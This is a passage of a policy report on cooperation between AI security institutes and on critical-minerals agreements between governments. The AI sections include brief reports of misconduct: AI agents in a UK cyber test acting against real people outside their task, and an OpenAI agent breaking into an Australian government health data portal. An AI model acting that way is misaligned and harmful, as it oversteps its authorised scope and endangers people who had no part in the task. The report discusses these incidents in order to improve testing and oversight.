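Confidentiality is harder with three parties than with two. The company wants to protect trade secrets and details of unfixed weaknesses, and each government has its own rules on releasing documents. The simplest arrangement is for the company to give the same material directly to both institutes, which can then discuss what they have both seen. Anthropic did this under separate agreements with each institute when they tested early versions of the system it uses to detect attempted misuse. Sharing findings with a third institute is much harder if it has no agreement with the company.

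Some findings are too sensitive to share through ordinary channels. Experts from the US National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency reviewed records of o1's attempts at the cyber tasks. If such a review produces a classified finding, a partner's staff need security clearance and a secure way to receive it. The published summary of the 2024 memorandum does not mention classified material. Close allies already exchange intelligence through other channels, but a newer partner might receive only the public version of a report.

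The institutes then have to choose which tests to share. If both run the same tasks with the same settings, they can check each other's results. But each extra copy of a private task makes a leak more likely, and a model trained on leaked answers will score too well. A reasonable compromise is to share the testing software and some of the tasks and keep the rest private. The American institute already runs many of its tests on Inspect, an open-source framework that the British institute built. Institutes that share software can still test differently. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic repeatedly objected to the lack of standardisation between the British and American tests.

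Security during a test has become a practical problem too. In August 2026 the British institute reported that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had acted against real people, well outside their task. According to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute then paused its highest-risk cyber tests, tightened controls on internet access, introduced live monitoring and reviewed how it designs tests. It resumed most of its testing around the start of October. Partners sharing a test should agree beforehand who can stop it and who contacts anyone affected, since an agent with internet access can cause harm in a country that had no part in the test.

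Through a staff exchange, a visiting researcher can learn practical details that never reach a written report. The visitor needs clearance, an employer who pays, and a clear rule on which companies' models they may see. Published summaries of the agreements mention exchanges but give no numbers or lengths of stay, so it is hard to judge how much the exchanges have achieved.

Finally, the partners have to decide what to publish. In the 2024 joint report, each institute wrote up its own results, which let them disagree openly and let the British institute withhold its biology findings. The institutes gave Anthropic their initial findings before the model's release and published the report four weeks after it. Britain and Canada, but not the United States, have since signed the declaration reproduced in the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), whose signatories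 promise to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format.

### New names and a turn towards measurement

In 2025, Britain replaced "safety" with "security" in its institute's name, and the United States dropped "safety" from its own. The American institute, now called CAISI, still kept testing models, including one from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Observers had expected it to turn from safety towards speeding up AI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

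The new priorities also appear in the Technology Prosperity Deals. According to the White House, the deal with Britain "strengthens and refocuses" the partnership between the institutes. They are to exchange best practices in metrology (the science of measurement) and in developing standards for AI models, improve their understanding of the most advanced models, and exchange staff. The White House's *The United States Signs Technology Prosperity Deals with Japan and Korea* describes a narrower plan for the Japanese and South Korean institutes, which will work with CAISI on "metrology and standards innovation". It doesn't mention the most advanced models or staff exchange in connection with the institutes.

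This could be a retreat from safety work or just a new description of it. Measurement was a weak point of the 2024 tests, and a common method would help institutes compare dangerous capabilities. However, none of the three White House summaries repeats the 2024 promise of a joint test. An institute could spend years on standards without ever examining a new model before release, and based on the American summaries for Japan and South Korea, it would have little reason to complain.

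Meanwhile, CAISI's access to models improved. NIST, the US standards agency and CAISI's parent body, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026 in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The agreements cover tests before and after release and allow testing in classified facilities. Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, so that testers can measure what a model can do when it does not refuse. By the time of the announcement, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on still unreleased models. A Commerce Department spokesperson told Axios that the older partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were continuing under updated memorandums.

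The announcement allows experts from across the US government to take part in the tests but does not mention foreign institutes. It also says part of CAISI's task is to understand "the state of international AI competition". A partner institute can share that interest when studying Chinese models, but it has more reason for concern if Washington begins to treat early knowledge of American models as a national advantage.

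### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

In July 2026 the British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, jointly tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Moonshot AI had released it on 16 July and planned to publish its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, by 27 July. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own computers, outside the developer's control. The institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July and updated it in August.

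One test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser and measures how far it gets towards exploiting them. The other is a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A complete attack on it has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The table also includes the American average on ExploitBench, from Shen (2026), *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, and the number of full exploits by GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, from The Decoder.

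| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws exploited fully, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Step reached in the 32-step attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 was well behind the American models but ahead of GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model in cyber tests a month earlier. It completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the best American models in earlier tests completed it in six or seven. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying.

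The assessment bases its estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability on ExploitBench alone, because the way Moonshot hosted the model allowed only a few tests. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The institutes switched off the American models' safeguards, so the scores compare what the models can do rather than what an ordinary user could get from them.

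Both institutes had previously tested Chinese models on their own. CAISI evaluated an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, on cyber skills, software engineering, science and mathematics, a wider range than the joint test covered. The UK AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro and found that they performed like leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The UK AISI said it had planned to test Kimi K3 on the same basis, but only once the weights were public. The joint results came out sooner, while companies still had a few days to prepare for the release.

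Joint work probably also made the result more credible. The United States has a commercial interest in finding that Chinese models lag behind, while Britain has no major developer of its own. Each institute also seems to have contributed what it already did well. CAISI tracks American and Chinese models over time, and the British institute has experience with simulated networks.

The institutes published a single set of results, so outsiders cannot tell whether they disagreed or which of them ran each test. The 2024 reports were less tidy but more informative on these points. A joint report could give a common conclusion followed by each institute's own scores on the same tasks.

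### Australia's memorandums with Canada and Britain

Australia signed its two memorandums before it had a working institute. The terms below come from summaries by the Australian government and the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The information on staff exchanges comes from the prime ministers' joint statement for Canada and from ITPro for Britain.

| Term | Australia-Canada, March 2026 | Australia-UK, May 2026 |
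|---|---|---|
| Information | AI technologies, risks, methods, tools and evaluations | Emerging capabilities and risks, and best practice in testing |
| Research | Reducing the risks of advanced AI | Measuring, testing and managing risks |
| Staff exchange | Yes | Yes |
| International work | Recognised guidelines and best practice for evaluation | Support for the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science |
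| Earlier cooperation | Risks from AI-generated content | A 2024 memorandum on online safety and security |
| Promise of access to models | None in the summary | None in the summary |

Australia's memoranda with Canada and Britain are nearly interchangeable. The Canadian one builds on more shared research, because the two countries had already led work on AI-generated content in the international network. The British one gives Australia a more experienced partner. EIN Presswire's *AI experts cautiously optimistic about Government’s AI Safety Institute announcement* (2025) put the British institute's budget at £66 million a year and its technical staff at more than 100. Neither memorandum's summary includes a commitment like the 2024 US-UK promise to carry out at least one joint test, which outsiders could check.

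It is uncertain whether the Australian institute, which the government had planned to establish in the first half of 2026, is fully operating yet. *Kate Conroy appointed inaugural general manager of Australian AI Safety Institute* (2026), an unsigned web article and a weak source, names Conroy, a philosopher and former military officer, as its first head. It gives a budget of A$29.9 million over four years and describes the institute as still preparing to open. In November 2026, the news site Arab48 reported a government statement that the institute would provide technical expertise to a planned AI regulator. This confirms the government's plans but does not show that staff have begun testing models. If the budget figure is right, the institute's annual funding is well under a tenth of its British counterpart's, and its partners will be teaching it for some time before they get much in return.

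The value of such memorandums, including Canada's with South Korea, depends heavily on what each side can offer. Two small institutes can usefully divide up research on testing methods or on particular languages, but a memorandum between them does not help either get access to an unreleased American model.

### When Washington restricts access

Events in September 2026 showed how much Britain's institute depended on American consent. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without letting the institute test it first. The institute had never before missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep their newest models from the British institute until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed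 the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

A senior American official said the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before sharing the models with partners. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes the official as saying that this had been American policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". The concern has some substance. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* notes that the report came a day after Australia disclosed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal. A model that can find unknown flaws in American systems is dangerous, whoever has it, until those flaws are fixed. That is a reason for a short delay with a fixed end, but the reports do not mention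 a deadline for the American review.

The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, had already answered questions about Mythos 5.1 in a letter to a parliamentary committee. He said that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model, and that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. The institute told ITPro that it was still working closely with the US government and both companies. According to Enikos' *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, Anthropic had announced that it was working with the US government to extend access to more domestic and foreign partners as soon as possible.

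Access then improved, at least partly. In October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he did not name the others. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* quotes Narayan as saying, "When you're reliant on someone else's technology, you have to be clear-eyed".

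The 2024 memorandum gave Britain little to appeal to. Its summary contains promises between the two institutes, while the request came from the White House's cyber office and went to private companies. A more useful clause would cover each government as a whole, and could commit it to give notice before asking a company to withhold a model, state a reason, and set a date for reviewing the decision. A non-binding clause like this could not have forced the White House to share Mythos 5.1, but it would have given British officials a procedure to invoke and a review date to ask about.

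Smaller countries are more vulnerable to losing access to advanced models. The Australian Academy of Science's *To make AI work for Australia's interests* reports that Australian researchers and companies lost access to the most advanced models in 2026, when the United States restricted their use to American nationals. Australia cannot rely on Britain for information about these models, because British testers may also lack access or may have signed contracts that prevent them from sharing what they know. However, any institute with enough computing power can test open-weight models without permission, and developers cannot withdraw them after release, so they are a sensible speciality for a small institute.

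### What happens after a bad result

The published summaries of the US-UK, Australia-Canada and Australia-UK memorandums contain no procedure for what to do if two institutes find, a week before a model's release, that it can help an amateur carry out a serious attack. They do not provide for delaying the release or warning other governments, and they do not specify whether one institute may publish the finding if the other objects. The 2024 test reports include a disclaimer that readers should not take the results as a sign that a model is or is not safe to release.

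The institutes have good reasons for caution. They tested a few abilities for a short time, and companies that give access voluntarily might stop if an institute began to issue verdicts. Private findings can also lead to improvements. Anthropic reports that government testers found a range of weaknesses in its misuse-detection system before and after release, and that the findings helped it strengthen its protections. This is good evidence that testing helps when a company wants to act on the results, but it comes from the company itself, and testing is harder to make useful when a developer doesn't cooperate.

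Only domestic law can compel a developer that refuses to cooperate. Arab48 reports that an Australian plan would require companies to allow independent safety evaluations and to notify the government quickly of serious incidents. The new regulator could fine companies that fail to comply, though the government has not announced the size of the fines or a starting date. The plan followed the break-in at the health data portal, which OpenAI reported to Australia about three months after it happened. Such a law would also strengthen the Australian institute's position abroad, because the institute could give its partners test results they could not otherwise obtain.

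Parliaments also struggle to find out what the institutes do with bad results. The House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained in September that it had asked to meet the British institute in July and waited almost two months for a reply, which proposed a date when the committee's members were unavailable. Two institutes could help, without revealing any secrets, by publishing a yearly count of the models they had tested together, the serious problems they had reported to developers, and the number that the developers had fixed before release.

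## Writing commitments on critical minerals

A minerals agreement has to change what companies and their lenders are willing to do, because companies usually build the refineries. A new refinery needs hundreds of millions of dollars, permits, customers and a price that covers its costs. Two AI institutes, by contrast, can begin joint work with the staff and computers they already have.

The most detailed American text is the *United States-Australia Framework* (2025), published by Australia's Department of Industry. Eight days after it was signed, President Trump and the Japanese prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, signed the similar *United States-Japan Framework* (2025), published by the White House. The UK Government's memorandum of February 2026 has the same outline. Dollar amounts below are in US dollars unless marked A$.

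| Tool | Australia | Japan | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint project selection | Projects that fill gaps in priority supply chains | Also magnets, batteries, catalysts and optical materials | Projects that fill gaps in priority supply chains |
| Public finance | At least $1 billion within six months | Support within six months, no amount | No amount or deadline |
| Buyers of the output | In the two countries | In the two countries and, where appropriate, like-minded ones | In the two countries |
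| Stockpiles | Use of American stockpiles and Australia's reserve | A possible "mutually complementary" arrangement | Not mentioned |
| Permitting | Accelerate, streamline or deregulate | Accelerate, streamline or deregulate | Streamline |
| Asset sales | New or stronger powers to review and deter | New or stronger powers, within domestic law | Existing powers to review, deter and, if necessary, restrict |
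| Response group | US energy secretary and Australian resources minister | US energy secretary and Japanese industry minister | None |
| Pricing | "Price floors or similar measures" | "Pricing measures", no mention of a floor | High-standard marketplaces, no mention of a floor |

### Choosing and financing projects

Joint selection helps two governments avoid funding rival projects. If Washington and Canberra each subsidised a gallium plant, the plants could compete for the same few customers. Officials who compare applications can back one plant and spend the rest of the money on another gap in the supply chain. The Australian framework sets no criteria for choosing projects and does not require the governments to explain their choices, so a rejected company has no standard to cite in challenging the decision.

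Japan's longer list of products suits a country with many manufacturers and few mines. It also includes finished magnets, the stage at which China's share is highest. Of the three texts, only the British one states that each government intends to tell the other about investments that could significantly affect domestic capabilities in both countries.

All three texts mention loans, guarantees, equity and insurance, and each divides the risk differently. A government that makes a loan expects repayment with interest, so the project needs revenue fairly soon. With a guarantee, a private bank lends the money and the government pays only if the borrower defaults. Equity means buying shares, which earn nothing unless the company succeeds. Equity is often the most useful option for an unproven refinery because the company owes no repayments in the years before it starts selling, but taxpayers can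 lose the whole stake.

It is unclear how much money Australia and the United States promised. The framework mentions at least $1 billion for projects "located in each" country, which could mean $1 billion from each government, $1 billion for each country's projects or $1 billion in total. Australia's Department of Industry announced that each government would provide at least $1 billion, while an American fact sheet gave a combined figure of $3 billion, according to MIA's *Australia and US sign framework for critical minerals, rare earths* (2025). *Summary of Bilateral Critical Minerals Deals (2025-2026)*, by the American energy security group SAFE, also uses the $3 billion figure, but it wrongly classes the framework as binding. At least $1 billion from each government is the reading that fits both announcements. The phrase "taking measures" is still loose enough that the governments could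 count an approved loan before the borrower had received any of it.

The framework does not mention the $8.5 billion project pipeline, which the governments announced separately as the value of a list of priority projects. Two contributions of $1 billion each would cover less than a quarter of it. Gray reports that the pipeline was worth about A$13 billion after a revaluation in January 2026. US$8.5 billion was already worth about A$13 billion when the leaders signed, so the new figure does not show that the pipeline grew.

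Gray also counts more than $2.2 billion in letters of interest that the Export-Import Bank of the United States (EXIM), a public lender, issued for seven projects. In a letter of interest, a lender states that it may finance a project it has not yet fully checked. The letter is not a loan and provides no money for construction.

Alcoa, an American aluminium company, and Sojitz, a Japanese trading house, plan to recover 100 tonnes of gallium a year at Wagerup in Western Australia, where Alcoa already refines bauxite. Australia offered up to $200 million in concessional equity, meaning it would accept a lower return than a private investor, and the US Department of Defense agreed to take a stake of unspecified size. The project needs no new mine because the raw material already passes through the site. The Nolans rare earth project, owned by the Australian company Arafura, does need a new mine.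 Australia committed $100 million in equity to it, and the US Export-Import Bank (EXIM) could add up to $300 million.

Japan's framework does not specify a funding amount. Japan's promise to invest $550 billion in the United States is part of a separate trade agreement, as SAFE notes. Britain's memorandum does not specify an amount either. The UK government's *New UK-US partnership to drive investment and bolster critical minerals supply chains* mentions up to £50 million for critical minerals, but that money is part of Britain's own strategy, which aims to ensure that by 2035 no single country supplies more than 60% of British demand for any critical mineral.

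### Finding buyers before the plant opens

An offtake contract helps a company borrow. A miner that has sold half its future output to a reliable customer for ten years can show the contract to a bank as evidence of future revenue. The price clause affects how much this reassures the bank. If the buyer pays the market price on the day of delivery, the miner still bears the price risk, and its revenue will halve if the price halves.

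The Australian framework promises support for the "finalization of offtake arrangements" without identifying the buyer, which could be a manufacturer or a public stockpile. The British text refers only to private-sector offtake, so the British government has not suggested that it will buy anything itself.

All three frameworks steer the output of supported projects to buyers in the signatory countries. Countries that helped pay for a refinery can reasonably expect some of its metal, but the producer then has fewer buyers competing for its output. Japan's framework also allows for buyers in like-minded countries, which gives producers more choice. Gray advises Australian companies to keep their European, Japanese and South Korean customers in case American policy changes.

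### Permits, maps and asset sales

According to Gray, mines in Australia and the United States often take more than a decade to get from discovery to production, partly because of permitting. Officials can speed up permitting by setting deadlines for decisions, running environmental and heritage reviews at the same time, or dropping requirements. Deadlines and parallel reviews don't change what a company has to prove. Dropping requirements is deregulation, which the British text leaves out. None of the three texts sets a target in months, and some of the authorities that would have to act did not sign, including the Australian states, which grant most of the country's mining leases.

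Geological mapping makes the search for new deposits cheaper. Public surveys publish data on rock types, magnetic fields and old drill holes, which companies use to decide where to drill. Very little money goes into this search. CSIS's *Unpacking the U.S.-Australia Critical Minerals Framework Agreement* reports that Australia attracted $64 million of rare earth exploration in 2024, about 45% of the total, so worldwide spending was roughly $140 million. A modest public survey could therefore make a noticeable difference to exploration, but it would not ease the shortage of refineries. All three texts also allow the governments to do geological mapping in other countries.

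A government that reviews asset sales can block the sale of a mine or attach conditions to it, typically to keep a company linked to a rival state from taking control. None of the three texts names China. Australia and Japan committed to work on new or stronger powers, which may require legislation. Britain committed to use the powers it has, which outsiders can check more easily by looking at what the government did when a sale came up. If a government blocks a sale, the owner loses a bidder, perhaps the only one, and the government may then have to find the money to keep the mine open.

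### What the response groups do

The American energy secretary and the Australian resources minister lead a Critical Minerals Supply Security Response Group. The energy secretary also leads a nearly identical "rapid" response group with Japan's industry minister. Each group is meant to identify priority minerals and weak points in supply, then draw up a plan to deliver processed minerals faster.

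Despite their name, the groups mostly do planning. The frameworks do not define an emergency, require either government to release metal in one, or set how often the groups should meet. Either government can request a meeting, to be held within ten days. Britain has the same ten-day clause but no group, so in a sudden shortage its formal position would not be much worse than Australia's. The groups' main advantage is probably that their leaders are senior enough to give orders to the agencies that hold stocks and approve loans. A firmer clause would name a trigger, such as a month without export licences from a dominant supplier, and list what each government would then do.

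### How a price floor works

Lithium shows why mining companies want a guaranteed price. Battery-grade lithium carbonate in East Asia cost more than $80,000 a tonne in late 2022 and about $10,000 by mid-2024, according to Gray. Even a company that had planned for a quarter of the 2022 price would have received only half the revenue it expected.

Some analysts think Chinese producers drove the price down to force out foreign competitors, while others think it fell because subsidised Chinese companies were competing fiercely with one another. The cause affects how long a price floor has to last. Producers who sell cheaply to eliminate competitors will want to raise prices afterwards, so a floor that keeps those competitors in business may be needed for only a few years. If Chinese producers simply have lower costs, support may have to continue for as long as a government wants the mine open.

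Suppose that a government sets a price floor of $20,000 a tonne for a mineral, the market price is $10,000, and domestic producers sell 5,000 tonnes a year. The support is worth $10,000 a tonne, or $50 million a year. Who pays for it depends on how the government maintains the floor.

| Method | What happens to the 5,000 tonnes | Who bears the $50 million |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidy | Producers sell at $10,000 and the government pays them the difference | Taxpayers |
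| Purchase contract | A buyer pays $100 million for metal worth $50 million | Taxpayers if the buyer is a public agency; otherwise a manufacturer and its customers |
| Minimum import price | Imports cannot enter below $20,000, so domestic producers can charge that too | Manufacturers and their customers |

A subsidy leaves manufacturers with cheap metal, but it costs the government more when the market price falls. With a floor of $20,000 a tonne and output of 5,000 tonnes a year, the government would pay $25 million a year at a market price of $15,000 and $75 million at $5,000. A dominant supplier could therefore make the policy more expensive by cutting its prices. The level of the floor matters even more. If a government had set a lithium floor of $40,000 in late 2022, about half the market price at the time, it would have owed $30,000 a tonne by mid-2024, or $150 million a year on the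 same output. A sensible contract would limit the quantity covered, set an end date, and perhaps require producers to pay money back when prices are high.

Under a purchase contract, a public agency can store the metal and sell it later. If the price recovers to $20,000, the agency gets its $100 million back, less the cost of storage. If the price never recovers, taxpayers have paid the same as under a subsidy, plus the cost of storage.

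A minimum import price doesn't appear as spending in the government's budget, but it can cost the economy more than the other two methods because it also raises the price of imports. If the country's manufacturers use 8,000 tonnes a year, 3,000 of them imported, and keep buying the same amount, their costs rise by $80 million. Domestic producers receive $50 million of this. The other $30 million goes to the treasury if the government charges a duty, or to foreign sellers if they raise their prices to the minimum. Foreign magnet makers still pay $10,000 a tonne, so they could undercut domestic ones unless the measure also covered imported magnets.

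The Australian framework does not specify which of these methods to use, which minerals to cover, what the price would be or who would pay. It describes a system in which "those who adopt the standards can trade freely" within a pricing framework. This implies a group of countries that trade at supported prices among themselves and shut out cheaper metal from producers that do not meet the standards, which could conflict with world trade rules. Britain's text includes the high-standard marketplaces but not the price floor, and the agreements with Ukraine and the Democratic Republic of Congo have no price floor either. Gray therefore overstates the similarity in finding such language in every bilateral agreement.

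Japan has since gone further than its framework. In the March 2026 *United States-Japan Action Plan for Critical Minerals Supply Chain Resilience*, from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the two governments agreed to discuss "border-adjusted price floors", which would raise the price of cheap imports to a set minimum. They would begin with a few minerals but did not identify them, according to *US, Japan to focus rare earths cooperation on select group of minerals*. They also agreed to discuss how to keep manufacturers competitive, which suggests they recognise that manufacturers would pay more for minerals. Because the governments have committed only to discussions, mining companies cannot yet use these commitments to secure loans.

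### Project Vault and competing stockpiles

The United States is also planning to become a large buyer of minerals. Around the time of the February 2026 minerals meeting in Washington, President Trump announced Project Vault, a stockpile of cobalt, lithium, gallium and other minerals. According to Gray, EXIM is to lend the project $10 billion, which the government describes as the bank's largest single transaction, and private investors are to add about $2 billion. Project Vault would buy and store metal for a group of American manufacturers.

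Such a buyer could support prices without a formal floor by buying when they are low and selling when they are high. According to Gray, Vault would stabilise prices only if it did this openly and did not trade for political reasons. The manufacturers' interests may conflict with this, because they want metal most when it is scarce and gain nothing from supporting the price of something they have to buy. Long-term sales to Vault could give mining companies in allied countries some protection if American tariffs made other sales harder.

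Australia's reserve also plans to buy gallium, and Gray warns of "duelling stockpiles". For example, if a mine closure takes 100 tonnes off the market and the two reserves each respond by buying 50 tonnes, manufacturers are short of 200 tonnes and the price rises further than it would have without the stockpiles. In a glut, both reserves can sell to avoid losses and push the price below what producers can survive. Small markets such as gallium are especially exposed, because even a minor government purchase can be large relative to the market.

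Gray recommends that the two governments agree on principles for when to buy minerals and when to release them. They could also each stockpile different minerals, or share their buying plans in confidence, since publishing the plans would move the price. The Australian framework only mentions using both countries' stockpiles. Japan's "mutually complementary" arrangement comes closer to a solution, because one country could store metals that the other lacks. But a country that leaves gallium to its partner needs assurance that it will get some in a crisis, and the Japanese framework gives neither country a right to the other's stock. Vault is meant to serve American manufacturers, which makes it harder for the United States to promise a partner access.

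### Who gets to invest or buy first

Australia, Japan and Britain did not give American companies a first claim on their minerals. Four other partners accepted some form of priority.

| Partner | Main access clause | Binding? | How the agreement ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thailand | The two governments "expect to have first opportunity to invest" in mineral assets for sale | No | Either government can leave at any time |
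| Malaysia | Good-faith priority for American investment | No | Either government can leave at any time |
| Ukraine | A US agency can negotiate to buy output on market terms | Yes | Only when both governments agree |
| Democratic Republic of Congo | American investors can make the first offer for listed projects | Yes | Five years after either government gives notice |

The Thai clause, printed in full in The Nation (Thailand)'s *Full MOU unveiled for Thailand–US cooperation on global critical minerals* (2025), covers assets sold in Thailand or by any company based there. Tilleke & Gibbins' *Thailand's Critical Minerals MOU with the United States*, a law firm's commentary, calls it the most debated provision. The IEA's *US-Thailand Memorandum of Understanding* treats it as a commitment to give the United States a right of first opportunity. In The Nation (Thailand)'s *Rare earth deal tied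 to Trump tariff cuts*, the Thai government says the phrase expresses goodwill and gives no preference, because Thai mining law requires open bidding.

Thailand has the better legal argument because the governments only "expect" the opportunity, domestic law takes precedence, and the memorandum is not binding. But the word "first" suggests more than goodwill, and an American company that lost an auction could ask its embassy to complain. Gray adds that the clause could conflict with Thailand's investment treaties if the government later treated investors from other countries worse because of it.

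The dispute may not matter much in practice. The head of Thailand's mining department told The Nation that the country has no commercially viable rare earth deposits and no operating rare earth mine. It imports raw material, mainly from Australia, and processes it for export. The clause would therefore apply mostly to processing plants. In return, Thailand obtained a provision it wanted, which says investment projects "will include" technology transfer and training.

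Malaysia's text, reproduced in the American Presidency Project's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), is more openly one-sided. Both governments will work in good faith to prioritise investment from the United States, but Malaysian investors get no similar priority. Technology transfer appears only in the preamble. Malaysia made a more valuable promise in the trade agreement announced the same day. *Malaysia Commits To Expedient Development Of Critical Minerals, Rare Earths* (Sucedaram, 2025) reports that the country agreed not to ban or limit exports of critical minerals to the United States.

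Ukraine's agreement with the US, published in the Kyiv Independent's *The full text of the US, Ukraine minerals agreement*, requires new mining licences to let the US International Development Finance Corporation (DFC), a public investment agency, negotiate for output on market terms. For a set period, the licence holder also cannot offer anyone else materially better terms for similar output. The American buyer is not entitled to a discount or a fixed share. These terms are narrower than "first choice" of Ukraine's minerals, a phrase that Gray attributes to Ukrainian officials and that people often use to describe the agreement.

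Licence holders who want to raise capital must also give the two countries' reconstruction fund information about the investment and, if the fund is interested, negotiate with it in good faith. According to Gray, Ukraine contributes half of the royalties from natural resource projects to the fund. SAFE puts the first American contribution at $75 million, and the value of any new American military aid counts as a further contribution. A separate partnership agreement contains the details, including how long the restrictions last and which buyers licence holders may not supply. Chambers' *Is it a mineral deal* noted that the agreement's text was not publicly available, so outsiders could not judge how far the American rights extend.

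### The Congolese right of first offer

A right of first offer lets its holder bid before anyone else, but the seller can refuse the bid. It is weaker than a right of first refusal, which lets the holder win by matching a competitor's bid. According to allAfrica's *East Africa*, the agreement with Congo applies the right of first offer to a Strategic Asset Reserve, a list of mineral deposits, gold assets and unlicensed exploration areas that Congo draws up and keeps adding to.

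When a project on the list becomes available, Congo notifies a joint committee of five officials from each country. American investors have three months to submit a proposal. Each investor that submits one gets three months to negotiate, renewable once, so the American priority lasts up to nine months. "Aligned persons", a defined category that can include Congolese investors, come next, with negotiating periods of up to three months each. If Congo has not accepted a proposal after a year, the committee discusses what to do and can extend the periods. The process sets no date after which other bidders may take part.

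Commentators have sometimes overstated the scope or length of this right. Oeil d'Afrique's *RDC-USA : neuf mois de priorité pour les entreprises américaines* (2026) points out that the "right of first look" often mentioned in the press is not in the agreement. The IEA's *DRC-US Strategic Partnership Agreement* describes American investors as having nine months to negotiate, but three of those months are for preparing a proposal.

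Congo makes the final choice, although it can accept only a proposal that supports sales to the American market. Projects in a separate category qualify for tax incentives if American or aligned investors control them. Other investors can together own at most 40% of such a project at first, and at most 10% after twenty years. Congo and its state companies must also offer minerals for export from both kinds of project to American and aligned buyers first, on commercially comparable terms.

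### Secure supply or exploitation?

The governments that signed these texts describe them as exchanges. The Embassy of the Democratic Republic of the Congo in Washington presents the agreement as part of a peace effort that will protect Congo's security, sovereignty and development. In a joint statement carried in allAfrica's *Congo-Kinshasa*, both governments speak of growth and stability for their peoples. The agreement mentions Congo's interest in diversifying its partners and processing more of its minerals at home, and it allows partnerships with other countries. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) describes an American economic stake in a free and peaceful Ukraine. In Khaosod English's *Thai Opposition Slams Anutin for Unannounced Rare Earth MOU With Trump* (2025), a Thai government spokesman said that Thailand lacked the expertise to develop rare earths alone.

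The economic case behind these statements is sound. A country with mineral deposits but no capital may get nothing from them for decades, and new investors can improve its bargaining position with existing ones. American manufacturers get a supply of metal that a rival government cannot easily cut off.

Critics reply that the poorer country gives up more. Public Citizen, an American consumer advocacy group, calls Congo's asset reserve "essentially a shopping list" for American companies. The group's *Trump's U.S.-Malaysia Deal* argues more broadly that Trump uses opaque bilateral deals to pressure other countries and bypass Congress. Fifty-four members of Congress wrote to the administration in August 2026 with concerns about human rights, the environment, local development and congressional oversight, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026), an article from a Rwandan newspaper.

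The charge of exploitation is weak for Thailand and Malaysia, which can leave their agreements at any time and have granted no mining rights. It is stronger for Ukraine, which negotiated during a war, received no security guarantee and cannot leave without American consent. But the requirement that sales be on market terms limits how much Ukraine can lose on each one.

Congo's agreement is the most uneven as written. Congo "shall" list its assets within thirty days, let American companies make the first offer and change its tax law, while the United States "intends" to mobilise finance but has no obligation to spend anything. On security, the two governments promised only to "explore" a further memorandum. The exclusive period also means that a rival bidder willing to pay more in the second month must wait, and may invest elsewhere. However, Congo can reject a poor offer, and the agreement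 specifies that the process should not freeze assets or deprive the country of a fair return. Whether the process works that way will depend on how many American companies bid, because two or three competing offers would protect Congo better than the clause does.

Much of the eastern territory is also outside the government's control. Corneille Nangaa, who leads a rebel coalition that includes the M23 group, told Reuters that some of the sites on offer may already belong to other partners. The Congolese presidency called this concern speculative and promised to respect valid contracts, according to the Straits Times' *Rebel leader denounces US-DRC minerals deal one year after Goma's fall*.

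### The challenge in Congo's Constitutional Court

On 21 January 2026, Congolese lawyers and human rights defenders asked the Constitutional Court to review the agreement, allAfrica's *Congo-Kinshasa* reports. According to Common Dreams, they argue that parliament must review and approve any change to laws or the constitution. The agreement took effect when the two governments signed it on 4 December 2025, before any vote. The presidency maintains that it acted within its constitutional powers, but a deputy prime minister told Reuters in January that parliament would receive the agreement for approval in March and that the government had the votes. In August, Gray described the constitutional questions as still before the courts.

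The dispute centres on Article XII, in which Congo promises to amend a 2014 tax law within twelve months, by 4 December 2026. The changes include ten years of stable taxes for investors and refunds of value added tax within 90 days. Congo also promises to undertake "any legislative and constitutional reforms" needed to bring its law into line with the agreement.

In May 2026, President Félix Tshisekedi used that phrase to support his claim that the agreement required Congo to amend its constitution, which limits presidents to two terms. Responsible Statecraft's *DRC president claims Trump deal requires he seize another term* argues that the agreement does not call for any specific constitutional change, least of all to term limits. The agreement's text supports this, since none of its provisions concerns the presidency. In July the Constitutional Court opened the way to amending the constitution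 by referendum, but that was a separate case and left the minerals petition undecided.

Neema (2026), in *Will the U.S.-DRC Strategic Partnership Agreement Endanger U.S. Interests in the DRC?*, warns that Washington may harm its own interests by staying silent while Tshisekedi ties the agreement to a third term. If the negotiators had named the tax law and left out the constitution, American investors would have had the same promise of stable taxes, and Tshisekedi would have had no clause to cite for a third term.

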